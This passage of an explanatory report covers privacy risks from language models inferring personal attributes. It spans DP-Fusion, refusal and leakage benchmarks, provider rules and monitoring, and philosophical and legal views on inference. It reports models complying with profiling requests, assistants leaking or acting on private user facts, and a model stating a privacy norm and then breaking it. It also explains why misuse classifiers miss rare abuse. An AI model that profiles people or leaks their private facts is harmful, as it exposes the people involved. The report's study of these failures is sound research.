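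The proof shows that the whole paraphrase satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where the protected unit is a group of marked words instead of a person's record. The bound ε grows with the number of tokens in the paraphrase. In experiments with a limit of 900 tokens, the average ε ranged from 16 to 66 with δ = 0.001. Even at 16, the factor e^ε is about nine million, so the formal bound alone gives little reassurance.

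The researchers therefore also attacked the paraphrases, using judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They gave an attacker the paraphrase, the original document with one group of marked details removed, and five candidates for the missing details. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time when the model had paraphrased the full document with an instruction to protect privacy. With *DP-Fusion*, the same attack succeeded 26% of the time at the strictest setting and 29% at the loosest.

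Blanking out the marked words before paraphrasing gave 28%, so the measured gain in privacy over deletion is small. The main advantage is that the paraphrase can keep a little more of the content. At the loosest setting, a language model judge preferred it to the version made from the blanked text 56% of the time.

A paraphrase written without the marked words cannot contain anything learned from them. The attacker still succeeded more than 20% of the time in that case, probably because the surrounding text can make one candidate more plausible than the others. The proof does not limit this kind of inference.

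An invented hospital note reads, "The patient has type 1 diabetes and injects insulin before meals." The hospital marks "type 1 diabetes" and uses the strictest possible setting, λ = 0. The model receives a blank followed by "and injects insulin before meals", and writes that the patient takes insulin with food. Replacing the marked words with any other diagnosis would not change the probability of that sentence, so the guarantee holds perfectly, with ε = 0, but anyone who knows what insulin is for can still infer diabetes.

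The marked diagnosis and the unmarked treatment are related, like the records of Athena and her twin. The hospital could mark "insulin" too, but the note may also mention blood sugar tests or a low-sugar diet, which hint at the same diagnosis.

*DP-Fusion* leaves the marking to experts or to software that detects personal details. One widely available detector missed 3.9% of the marked details in the court judgments, and the guarantee does not cover words the detector misses. Even a perfect detector of names and dates would miss "insulin", "yebo" and "hook turn", just as Azure's tool missed "yebo".

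A hospital could instead have a language model guess the diagnosis and mark every word that the guess relied on. The proof would then limit how much those words could influence the paraphrase. But the model might miss some clues that a stronger model would find.

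## Limiting what a model will infer or say

Rewriting protects text only if somebody edits it before a model reads it. It comes too late for the commuter if other people have already copied the comment about the hook turn, but the company that runs the model can still act. It can monitor accounts for misuse, or train the model to decline requests to profile people or to judge whether information is appropriate to share in a given setting. These measures try to control the model's behavior without removing its general knowledge.

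### Declining to profile people

Developers can teach a model to decline profiling requests, such as working out where a stranger lives, by training it on examples that pair these requests with polite refusals. The training data also needs harmless requests that look similar, or the model might refuse to say where a character in a novel lives.

In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models rarely refused to infer the personal attributes of Reddit users. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter built for another purpose may have caused them.

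Later tests of profiling seldom report refusals, but a model cannot have refused more often than it failed. On Yan and colleagues' unprotected examples, GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31.6%. Both probably refused far less often than that, since some of the failures must have been wrong guesses.

Evidence from October 2026 comes from Huang and colleagues' experiment on personal assistants, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played the recipient. Its instructions called it an "adversarial inference agent" and told it to infer private attributes of the person who wrote the message. It named the right fact in about a quarter of the cases in which GPT-6.1 Sol, under instructions to protect privacy, had never mentioned it. This figure is not a refusal rate, but it shows that openly stating the aim of uncovering private facts did not reliably make the model refuse.

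Models that accept images seem no stricter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models are good at inferring where a photograph was taken and seldom hold back. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark for models that accept images, found that refusal rates varied widely between models, languages and types of information, such as health or finance, so a request refused in one language may be answered in another. *MultiPriv* also warns that frequent refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

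### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI publishes separate rules for its models and its customers. The *Model Spec* (October 2025), which contains the rules for models, tells them not to answer "requests for private or sensitive information about people", and makes no exception for details that anyone could find on the web. It adds that what counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number.

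This rule covers at least some inferred facts. In one example, a user wants the contact details of all of a company's employees. An unacceptable reply would offer to guess email addresses from the employees' names and send messages to see which ones work.

Another rule lets models translate, summarise or classify sensitive material that the user supplies, such as an alumni directory with phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the material. However, the model must not infer missing parts of it. Neither rule clearly covers the commuter's comment, which states nothing sensitive but lets a reader work out the city.

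OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. They also forbid classifying people by their behaviour or traits, including "social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". Customers may not infer people's emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some restrictions.

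A published rule does not show how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but the main changes listed for August in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers. The usage policies bind the customer rather than the model, so a customer can break them without the model refusing.

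### Monitoring accounts

A model answers or refuses based on the contents of one conversation, but the provider can review everything an account does and might notice that a customer has submitted the post histories of thousands of strangers. Typically, a classifier program scores prompts and answers, and staff review the accounts it flags. OpenAI says that it monitors use and that people who break its rules may lose access but can appeal.

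Harmful profiling is probably a rare use of a model, which makes it hard to detect. Suppose that 100 of a provider's million accounts profile strangers. A classifier that flags 90% of those accounts and only 1% of the others would flag 90 harmful accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would have to examine more than a hundred accounts, on average, to find one offender. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any classifier for rare misuse.

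Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. Mireshghallah and Li report that, as of 2025, Anthropic could keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If somebody pastes in the commuter's comment and the classifier flags it, the provider may keep a copy without the commuter knowing.

Harmful profiling can also resemble ordinary summarising and searching, so Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect and block it. They suggest that the websites where people post could help, for instance by limiting how much user data a program can download. Such limits work whichever model the collector uses, but they don't protect someone whose few comments can be copied by hand.

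### The same inference in two settings

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Her theory, contextual integrity, describes each flow by five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information
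- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it flows, such as in confidence or with consent.

In an invented example, a woman uses an AI assistant that can read her messages. She has mentioned feeling sick in the mornings, has stopped ordering wine and wants an aisle seat on her next flight. The assistant infers an 80% chance that she is pregnant. It could disclose this inference in two settings.

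| Parameter | At the doctor's | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her assistant, filling in a medical form | Her assistant, answering an email about a business trip |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Probable pregnancy | Probable pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, with her approval, for her treatment | Without her knowledge, to arrange travel |

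A doctor needs to know whether a woman is pregnant before prescribing a drug that could harm a fetus. Her manager can book a flight without knowing, and might pass her over for a promotion after finding out. If the doctor and the manager start from the same prior, they learn the same amount. A limit on the change in odds, such as Ghosh and Kleinberg's ν, would therefore allow both of them to learn it or neither. Contextual integrity can distinguish the two cases because it also considers who learns the fact and on what terms.

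The theory is harder to apply to inferred facts than to stated ones. The manager may properly learn that the woman wants an aisle seat and no wine with dinner, since somebody has to arrange both. Workplace norms allow these requests but not the conclusion a reader may draw from them. Anyone applying the theory must therefore decide whether a message's content includes what a well-informed recipient will infer from it.

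### Testing a model's sense of context

*What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes ConfAIde, an early benchmark with four levels. At the easiest level, the model judges how sensitive a type of information is, such as a social security number. The next level adds a recipient and a purpose, such as giving the number to an accountant for a tax return. At the third level, Bob has told Alice a secret, and the model has to decide whether Alice should reveal it to Jane to make her feel better. At the fourth, colleagues discuss a surprise party for Alice during a meeting, and the model has to write a summary and a list of Alice's tasks without spoiling the surprise.

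At the third level, GPT-4 revealed the secret 22% of the time and the older ChatGPT model 93% of the time. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. In some replies, ChatGPT stressed how important the person's privacy was and then revealed the secret. These results are from 2023, but they show that a model can state a norm correctly and still break it.

Newer benchmarks test assistants that remember earlier conversations. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes one of them, CIMemories, which gives a model an invented user's profile and tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Labels record whether each fact is appropriate for each task, so medical history, for example, would be labeled inappropriate for a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because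 much of the published version of CIMemories lacks these labels.

*HEAMS* (November 2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks. Each task allowed some remembered details in the reply but not others. The table shows part of the results, in percent. MilaMem, one of the memory systems, has a filter that recalls only what the task requires.

| What the assistant could draw on | Forbidden details revealed | Tasks with a helpful reply | Tasks with a helpful reply and no leak |
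|---|---|---|---|
| No memories | 1.2 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| All memories, in the prompt | 50.8 | 94.7 | 29.1 |
| MilaMem | 35.3 | 74.9 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem with filter | 16.7 | 70.1 | 46.0 |

An assistant with every memory in its prompt was nearly always helpful, but it leaked so much that an assistant with no memory did better on the last measure. The filter cut MilaMem's leaks by more than half and made it only slightly less helpful, but more than half of the tasks still ended with an unhelpful reply or a leak.

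In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) tested longer exchanges in which one simulated person holds private information and another tries to get it. The models playing the holders shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

### Training on cases

Developers can turn such cases into training material through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple score for a reply would be

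score = share of required details included − share of forbidden details stated

Suppose a hotel booking must include the dates and a request for a vegetarian dinner, but must not mention the guest's diabetes or debts. A reply that includes both required details but also mentions the diabetes scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the same reply without the diabetes scores 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training of this general kind on about 700 invented examples, in which the model also learned to reason explicitly about the setting. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human labels, while keeping the model useful. PrivacyLens includes cases such as an assistant revealing an employee's job search to their manager.

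*It Takes Two* (2026) tested a different method, SELFCI, on CIMemories. SELFCI uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. After 48 tasks, a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of a user's attributes at least once without further training, about 21% when trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method, and less than 5% when trained with SELFCI.

Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its ability to tell necessary details from inappropriate ones. Such a model might mention a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if the original model passed them.

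The results are also weak evidence about inference, because benchmarks such as CIMemories and PrivacyLens mainly check whether a reply states a forbidden fact. Under the simple score above, a reply that asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medicine gets full marks because it never mentions diabetes. Training on that score does not penalize such hints. A developer could instead have a second model read each reply and guess the forbidden facts, then lower the score whenever a guess is right. The training would then protect against readers about as capable as the second model.

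### Promising never to state a fact

The simplest promise about conduct is that a model will never state a protected attribute. For a list V of words and phrases that name the attribute, the promise is that for every input x,

Pr[reply contains a term from V | x] = 0

A developer can keep this promise by checking every reply against the list before sending it, but a reader may still be able to infer the attribute. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's replies satisfied the promise in every case that Huang and colleagues tested, yet they still contained enough information to infer many of the facts.

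Instructing the assistant to include only the personal details that the recipient needed helped. The recipient could infer or read the fact in 40.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases without the instruction and 25.2% with it, while the share of replies that met all the needs relevant to the task hardly changed (95.1% without it, 94.8% with it). More reasoning mainly reduced explicit statements of the fact. Without the instruction, high reasoning effort cut the cases in which GPT-6.1 Sol named the fact from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the share in which the recipient could infer or read it fell only from 45.8% to 39.8%.

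The list also has to exist before the model writes anything, when nobody may know yet what belongs on it. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several conversations. In one case, an early conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent, and later ones link the user's next payment to that schedule and give the date. The assistant then has to write to the letting office about changing a payment date, which it can do without mentioning the arrears.

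Yang and colleagues told the answering model, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. They counted a disclosure if the model linked the user to the service, place and date in at least two of three attempts. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received all the conversations in full. The model was small and completed fewer than half of the tasks, so stronger models may behave differently. Each conversation was harmless alone, so checking conversations one at a time could not have prevented the disclosures.

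### Promising the same answer either way

A stronger guarantee is that the model's output will not change when only the protected attribute changes. Taken literally, this gives no protection, because the output depends only on the text the model receives. If a visitor from Sydney and a Melbourne resident post the same comment about a hook turn, the model names Melbourne for both, which satisfies the guarantee but still reveals where the resident lives.

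To mean anything, the promise has to cover the clues as well. Take two versions of the input, x and x′, that differ only in the material pointing to the attribute. For every possible reply y,

Pr[y | x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[y | x′]

and the same must hold with x and x′ swapped. For a recipient who already knows everything else in the input, a reply can then change the odds between the two versions by a factor of at most e^ε. This is differential privacy applied to clues in the prompt, much as *DP-Fusion* applies it to marked words.

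Huang and colleagues come close to testing this promise by comparing replies written with and without the sensitive notes. A large difference shows that the replies depended on the notes. Deleting only the name of the condition from the notes barely helped. With the privacy instruction in place, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases after the deletion, compared with 21.0% before. A list of glucose monitors and insulin still let the assistant work out what the user might need.

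Withholding the notes altogether works better, because a model's reply cannot depend on notes it never receives. Filters such as MilaMem's do this, although they can misjudge what a task requires. Other notes may also point to the same fact. An assistant that cannot see the medical notes may still infer the protected fact from a weekly order of sugar-free drinks, just as Athena's diagnosis can be inferred from her twin's record if that record stays in the database.

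The promise also applies to refusals. If an assistant says "I can't discuss that" only when its notes contain a diagnosis, the refusal reveals that there is one. To keep the promise, the assistant has to refuse about as often when the notes contain no diagnosis.

For the commuter, x is the comment as posted and x′ is the same comment without the reference to a hook turn. A model that meets the guarantee must answer a question about the writer's city in nearly the same way for both. It could decline both times or name the most common city both times. The guarantee is coherent once someone has marked the clues, but finding them all is an unsolved problem, which also makes rewriting unreliable.

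This promise also covers inferences that a model uses without stating them. Suppose a student mentions part-time work and a tight budget in one conversation, then asks for a good laptop in another. The model infers a low income and recommends only cheap machines. Because it never mentions income, it would not break a promise that covered only what it states. The student sees only one list and cannot tell that other people get a different one. An auditor could detect the difference by asking for laptop recommendations many times, with and without the earlier remarks, and comparing the lists.

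This kind of tailoring may be exactly what the student wants, but it can also steer people towards worse offers, and it does not always stay hidden. Some of Huang and colleagues' assistants acted on notes about a user's low income by telling the recipient that the user would accept a longer journey to save money. The inference may also appear in a model's written reasoning, and *A Comprehensive Survey* reports findings that reasoning traces can disclose additional private information.

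### Promising to infer only for permitted purposes

A developer could instead list the settings in which the model may use an inference. In terms of contextual integrity, the promise is that the model states or acts on an inference only if

(sender, recipient, subject, type, transmission principle) ∈ N

where N is the set of permitted flows. N can include the woman's doctor and exclude her manager. As a promise about conduct, it does not conflict with Dwork and Naor's theorem.

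A promise about what a model states or acts on is much easier to check than a promise about what it infers. A model that reads about a hook turn may connect it with Melbourne internally before it writes anything, whatever the user asked. An auditor can examine the model's replies and actions but has no reliable way to confirm that it made no such connection.

Rules that permit inference for certain purposes can preserve the inferences people need. In Mireshghallah's example, a 34-year-old trans woman who has taken oral oestradiol for three years asks a chatbot why her heart races and she gets short of breath on the stairs. The chatbot lists a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as a possible emergency. Asked the same question without the sensitive details, the chatbot dismissed that possibility. One example does not show how often this happens, but a rule against inferring health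 conditions would forbid an inference that could save her life.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies on models making sensitive inferences. It tells them to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user never mentions it. A model could not follow this rule without inferring something about the user's mental health.

The promise's weakness is that a model can rarely verify the setting. The type of information is clear from the text, but the model usually has only the user's word for who is asking, about whom and why. Someone who pastes in the commuter's comment can claim to have written it, and a manager can claim to be a doctor. OpenAI says it handles some misuse of user-supplied material outside the model because the model "will often not have sufficient context at its disposal".

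An organisation that runs a model for a known purpose can supply much of the missing information about who is asking and why. A hospital knows which doctor has logged in and which patient's record is open. It can block access for everyone else, log each request and investigate misuse. Patients' privacy then depends more on the hospital's access controls and staff than on the model's judgement. The operator of a general chatbot has no comparable knowledge of its users.

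These promises do not apply to other providers' models or to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Nobody monitors requests to a model run this way, and users can remove its filters or retrain it to stop refusing. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, refused none of the profiling requests in the 2023 test. A provider can therefore promise the commuter that its own service will not reveal the city, but it cannot promise that a determined stranger won't find another model that will.

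## Whether a correct inference violates privacy

Whether a provider owes the commuter a promise not to reveal their city depends partly on whether inferring the city would violate the commuter's privacy. The four inventors of differential privacy have all taken the view that a conclusion drawn from general knowledge does not violate privacy, three of them in a joint letter and Frank McSherry in a blog post, but several philosophers disagree.

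Neither differential privacy nor unlearning would prevent these three correct inferences, because each relies on patterns in other people's data. Someone sees a man smoking and infers that he has a raised risk of cancer. A shop infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant. A stranger runs a man's posts through a model and infers that he is gay.

The shop and the stranger have real counterparts. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) describes American retailers that tracked customers' purchases, waited until some of them bought baby products, and then looked for earlier purchases that had set those customers apart. With the resulting models, the retailers could detect a pregnancy before the customer knew about it. The paper also cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues that predicted sexual identity from Facebook data.

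### The defence of general knowledge

Ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography, among them Dwork, Naor, Aaron Roth and Adam Smith, signed *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, the 2021 reply to the study that predicted voters' race from census data. They give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who hears that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, because researchers discovered that smoking causes it. The experts write that to conclude that the researchers violated his privacy "is to define science to be a privacy attack", since they made the discovery before he was born.

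The experts add that the prediction depends on the input, not the person. If a woman changes her name or moves across the country, a program that guesses ethnicity from name and address may give a different answer, even though her ethnicity hasn't changed. They conclude that the prediction is not about her.

McSherry bases his distinction between "secrets from you", the data you hand over, and "secrets about you" on ownership. According to Tschantz and colleagues, he suggests that people may be entitled to privacy only for data they own. He calls the wider protection "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten, and objects that preventing inferences would stop people from using data and making scientific progress. He challenged his critics to explain why forgettability is a form of privacy, and in 2019 Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit answer.

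Wang and colleagues quote an early paper on private databases that makes a similar argument about control. If other people's records reveal something about one person's record (a "row"), that information "is not truly under the control of that row". An observer would still learn it even if the person retreated to a mountaintop cave.

These arguments succeed in defending research, but they do less to defend the shop, because the example of Mr S leaves out how the observer found out that he smokes. He may have lit a cigarette in the street, whereas the shopper gave the shop her purchase data. Even on McSherry's account, she can object if the shop uses that data in a way she never agreed to. Training the shop's model with differential privacy would not meet her objection, because it does not limit what the shop does with her data afterwards.

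The point about changing inputs is incomplete in a similar way. The program may not be about any particular woman, but once somebody enters her name and address, its answer is a claim about her. Mühlhoff calls this step crossing the "prediction gap". A model trained on past customers might give a 70% probability of pregnancy for people who buy what this woman buys. If the shop then sends her coupons for nappies, it is assuming that she is pregnant and treating her accordingly. Mühlhoff objects mainly to that assumption, while the experts' letter defends the statistic behind it.

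### What people reveal without meaning to

The man who posted online made his posts public himself. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that people can waive their right to privacy by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it. If so, they would seem to waive it too for whatever the visitor can infer from the picture. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the general principle that anyone who holds information without violating a right may infer whatever they can from it. On this principle, the stranger may draw any conclusion from the public posts, and the shop may do so from purchase records that it holds legitimately.

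Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that people waive a right only when they intend to. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder, which she wants to keep private. A researcher named Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so Rumbold and Wilson hold that Brian violates her right to privacy, even if she was naive to post it.

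The same reasoning has an awkward consequence. Suppose Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces the disorder from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept that he infringes her right merely by making the effort, even if he tells nobody. They soften this in several ways:

- Nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing. A guest who tastes a friend's bad coq au vin knows at once that the friend did not spend the summer at cookery school.
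- The duty applies only if the observer has reason to think that the fact was private and that the person would want it to stay private.
- An infringement can be justified. Telling the family that your sister has lost her job may be right if they can help her.

By this test, the person who sees the smoker probably does nothing wrong, since nearly every smoker knows what others conclude from a cigarette. The shopper may not know that her basket reveals a pregnancy. The man may not have meant his posts to reveal his orientation, and a stranger has good reason to think he would want to choose whom to tell.

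Rumbold and Wilson also apply the test to Radar, an app launched in 2014 by the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland. Radar scanned the public posts of everyone a user followed on Twitter and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. People protested, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after the launch. Rumbold and Wilson consider it a violation of privacy to detect suicidal thoughts from posts. They would allow a program that detects flu, because flu carries no stigma and people who post about their symptoms seem not to mind others knowing.

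Reasons to think that something is private vary between communities. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a married Orthodox Jewish woman, who may regard a photograph of herself with her hair down as highly private although most of her neighbours would not. They say that an observer should therefore consider whether someone belongs to a minority with its own norms. This creates a difficulty for their view, since the observer may have to infer her religion to find out which inferences she would mind.

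In *When Does Inference-making Violate Individuals' Privacy (Rights)?*, Gerdon and Longin (2025) propose studying what the public accepts. Surveys could help establish what most people expect, but they could easily miss a small group's norms, and a practice can be wrong even if most people accept it.

### What other people give away

Annabel could have kept her DNA offline. The shopper has less control, because what her purchases reveal depends on what other customers bought. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), call this the "tyranny of the minority". A few people who agree to disclose a trait can expose everyone who shares the more visible habits that go with it. They point out that privacy protection had relied on consent and anonymisation for 40 years. Neither helps the shopper, because the earlier customers may all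 have consented, and the shop can delete their names without making the model less accurate.

According to the cave argument, such inferences do not violate privacy because the person cannot control what other records reveal about her. Wang and colleagues conclude that they do, since the organisation that publishes those records can control what they reveal. People also give the organisation their data because they trust it to protect them. This is a fair reply for Alice, the patient in their hospital example. It works less well for someone who never dealt with the hospital, though the inference may be just as accurate for her.

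Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neural network that Kosinski and a colleague trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if the researchers had trained it with differential privacy, anyone could still have used it on any photograph. A person who feared this would have gained almost nothing by refusing to take part alone, and would have had to persuade others to refuse too. Tschantz and colleagues therefore regard differential privacy as a guide to an individual's choice about taking part, and limits on inference as a matter for the participants to decide collectively. They leave open whether the collective interest is privacy or some other value.

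Mühlhoff goes further and says everyone has a duty to ensure that the data they submit do not help others to treat people badly. This is a lot to ask of ordinary customers. A pregnant woman who buys vitamins adds a little to the shop's ability to recognise the next pregnant woman, but it would be odd to say that she wrongs that woman by shopping. The duty more plausibly falls on the shop, because it can see what the combined records make possible and chooses whether to build the model and whom to use it on.

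### Whether the guess has to be right

Someone who uses a model to profile people seldom knows which of its guesses are correct. Suppose that 50 of a website's 1,000 users are gay, and that a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950 users. A flagged user has about a 30% chance of being gay, compared with 5% for users overall. The model has learned a real pattern but is still wrong about most of the people it flags.

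On one philosophical view, people lose privacy only when somebody comes to know a fact about them. A 30% chance is not knowledge, so on this view the flagged users have lost no privacy. Even a far more accurate guess might not count as knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost sure of losing, but many philosophers deny that they know it before the draw, because the odds are the same for the winning ticket. A pregnancy score based on other customers' habits looks like the same kind of evidence. Mühlhoff discusses a related account by Michele Loi and Markus Christen, which covers only logically valid inferences and so excludes mere bets.

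The knowledge view faces a difficulty because more direct evidence is fallible too. Someone who searches a neighbour's bin and finds a used pregnancy test is relying on a test with a known error rate, but the search still seems a plain intrusion. A defender of the view could answer that the neighbour's pregnancy caused the test result, whereas statistics about other people have no such connection with her. But a pregnancy can also change what a woman buys, and a man's orientation can influence what he posts. The answer works best for the smoker, because a future cancer does not cause him to smoke.

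Mühlhoff argues the opposite, that a prediction can violate privacy even if it is false. A straight man whose employer thinks he is gay may lose his job just as a gay man would. One can object that this is discrimination based on a mistake, and that nobody has learned anything private about him. The objection seems right about what "privacy" means, but the man needs protection just as much. A rule against acting on such guesses would help both men, and nobody would have to establish which guess was correct.

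Wang and colleagues propose a separate limit on how confident an observer can be about each sensitive fact, low for HIV and higher for flu. Their method sorts records into groups and publishes which illnesses occur in each group, but not who has which. If a group contains one patient with cancer and one with HIV, a reader who knows that Alice is in it can assign each illness only a 50% probability. They prove that no grouping can satisfy a limit lower than the illness's frequency in the whole dataset. If 15% of the people in a table of smokers have lung disease, nobody can publish the table this way and keep readers' estimates below 15% for everyone in it.

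### Inferring, telling and acting

Brian told the newspapers about Annabel, while Holmes only drew a conclusion. Some philosophers deny that drawing a conclusion could by itself wrong her. They say that acquiring information is not an action, since people cannot simply decide what to believe. They also say that rights can restrict only how others obtain information and what they do with it. Rumbold and Wilson concede part of this when they excuse the dinner guest.

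The excuse is much weaker for anyone who profiles people with software. A shop has to collect purchase records, build a model and run it on a customer, and it could refrain from any of these steps. Someone who pastes a man's posts into a chatbot and asks about his orientation has also acted deliberately. A right against being profiled can therefore restrict these acts even if people have no right against what others believe about them.

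In his 2021 paper, Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy partly by the decisions that follow a prediction. Under his definition, someone's predictive privacy is violated if others predict sensitive information about them from many other people's data, against their will or without their knowledge, and the predictions lead to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. He leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on could also be a violation. The definition in the abstract of his later article, *Predictive privacy* (2023), no longer mentions decisions.

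The smoker example shows why the condition matters. A woman who sees her neighbour smoking and privately worries about his lungs has predicted something about his health from other people's data, quite possibly without his knowledge and against his will. Read literally, the shorter definition counts this as a violation, so the experts' complaint about science applies again. The longer definition counts an insurer secretly raising his premium as a violation, but not the woman's worry. It also does not clearly cover someone who profiles a former partner out of curiosity and never uses the result. Rumbold and Wilson's view handles that case better.

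The ease of making inferences matters more on some of these views than on others. If an inference from general knowledge doesn't violate privacy, then a million of them don't either, whatever other harm they do. But Rumbold and Wilson build on the philosopher Andrei Marmor's idea that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves to others. Most guests at a party keep that control even if one of them is Sherlock Holmes, but people have much less of it when a model can draw inferences from anyone's posts in seconds.

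Combining many clues has a similar effect. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that collected location tags from a person's posts and photographs and mapped them. A single tag may reveal little, but the map can show where the person lives and works.

Widespread inference could also weaken Rumbold and Wilson's argument, which relies partly on people not knowing what their words reveal. If everyone knew that a model could infer a city from a remark about traffic, posting the remark might begin to look like a choice to reveal the city. Few people know this yet, judging by how poorly participants in the *Beyond PII* study spotted such clues. Even people who know the risk may accept it to take part in a conversation, without intending to disclose where they live.

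### The guarantee that each view calls for

The table applies the main views to the three cases.

| What privacy protects | Smoker's cancer risk | Shopper's pregnancy | Man's orientation | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own data (McSherry) | No violation | Only if the shop misuses her purchases | No violation if the posts are public | Differential privacy or unlearning for training records, and limits on who may use the input |
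| Facts a person did not mean to reveal (Rumbold and Wilson) | Rarely a violation | Violation | Violation if he would want it private | A promise not to infer or state such facts |
| What others come to believe (Wang and colleagues) | Violation above a set probability | Violation above a set probability | Violation above a set probability | A limit on an observer's posterior |
| What others come to know | No violation | Rarely a violation | Rarely a violation | A promise that no observer can become certain |
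| Well-being and freedom, against decisions based on predictions (Mühlhoff, 2021) | Only if someone acts on it, such as an insurer | If the shop acts on it | If someone acts on it, even wrongly | Limits on how people use predictions |

Saeidian and colleagues contrast the causal standard behind differential privacy with a Bayesian one, which concerns what observers come to believe. Ghosh and Kleinberg's limit on the change in odds is Bayesian in this sense.

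The experts' complaint about science applies most directly to limits on belief, since a strict limit would forbid the smoking study whether the reader was an insurer or a doctor. Wang and colleagues can avoid this by setting a high limit for cancer risk and a low one for HIV. But somebody then has to decide how sensitive each fact is, and that moral judgement cannot be derived from the mathematics.

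Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that regulators should examine what a model can infer as well as what data a company stores, and uses the hook-turn comment as an example. Such an audit could show how well a provider's model infers pregnancy, but not when it is wrong to make that inference, because a doctor's assistant and a shop's advertising system may need the same ability.

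Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists" in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*. He argues that a promise of anonymity encourages people to supply data that companies then use to profile others, and he suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and the US Census Bureau adopted the method to protect the people it counts. His point about incentives is stronger, since a customer who trusts the guarantee may well share more. But the two protections are compatible. A shop can use differential privacy to protect the customers whose records train its model, and also refrain from using the model to guess whether other customers are pregnant.

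## Legal rules on inferences about people

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so regulators have to decide whether a dataset or a model can count as anonymous if people can draw inferences from it. The GDPR also gives people rights over information about them, which can include conclusions others have drawn. Other rules forbid organisations from making or using certain inferences. For example, a law could forbid a shop from guessing which of its customers are pregnant.

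### Anonymous data

In 2014 the EU's national privacy regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published a test for anonymity in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*. The test has three criteria: whether anyone can still single out a person, link records about them, or infer information about them. The regulators wrote that an effective method prevents all parties "from inferring any information in such dataset". They defined inference as the possibility of deducing one attribute, with significant probability, from the values of others.

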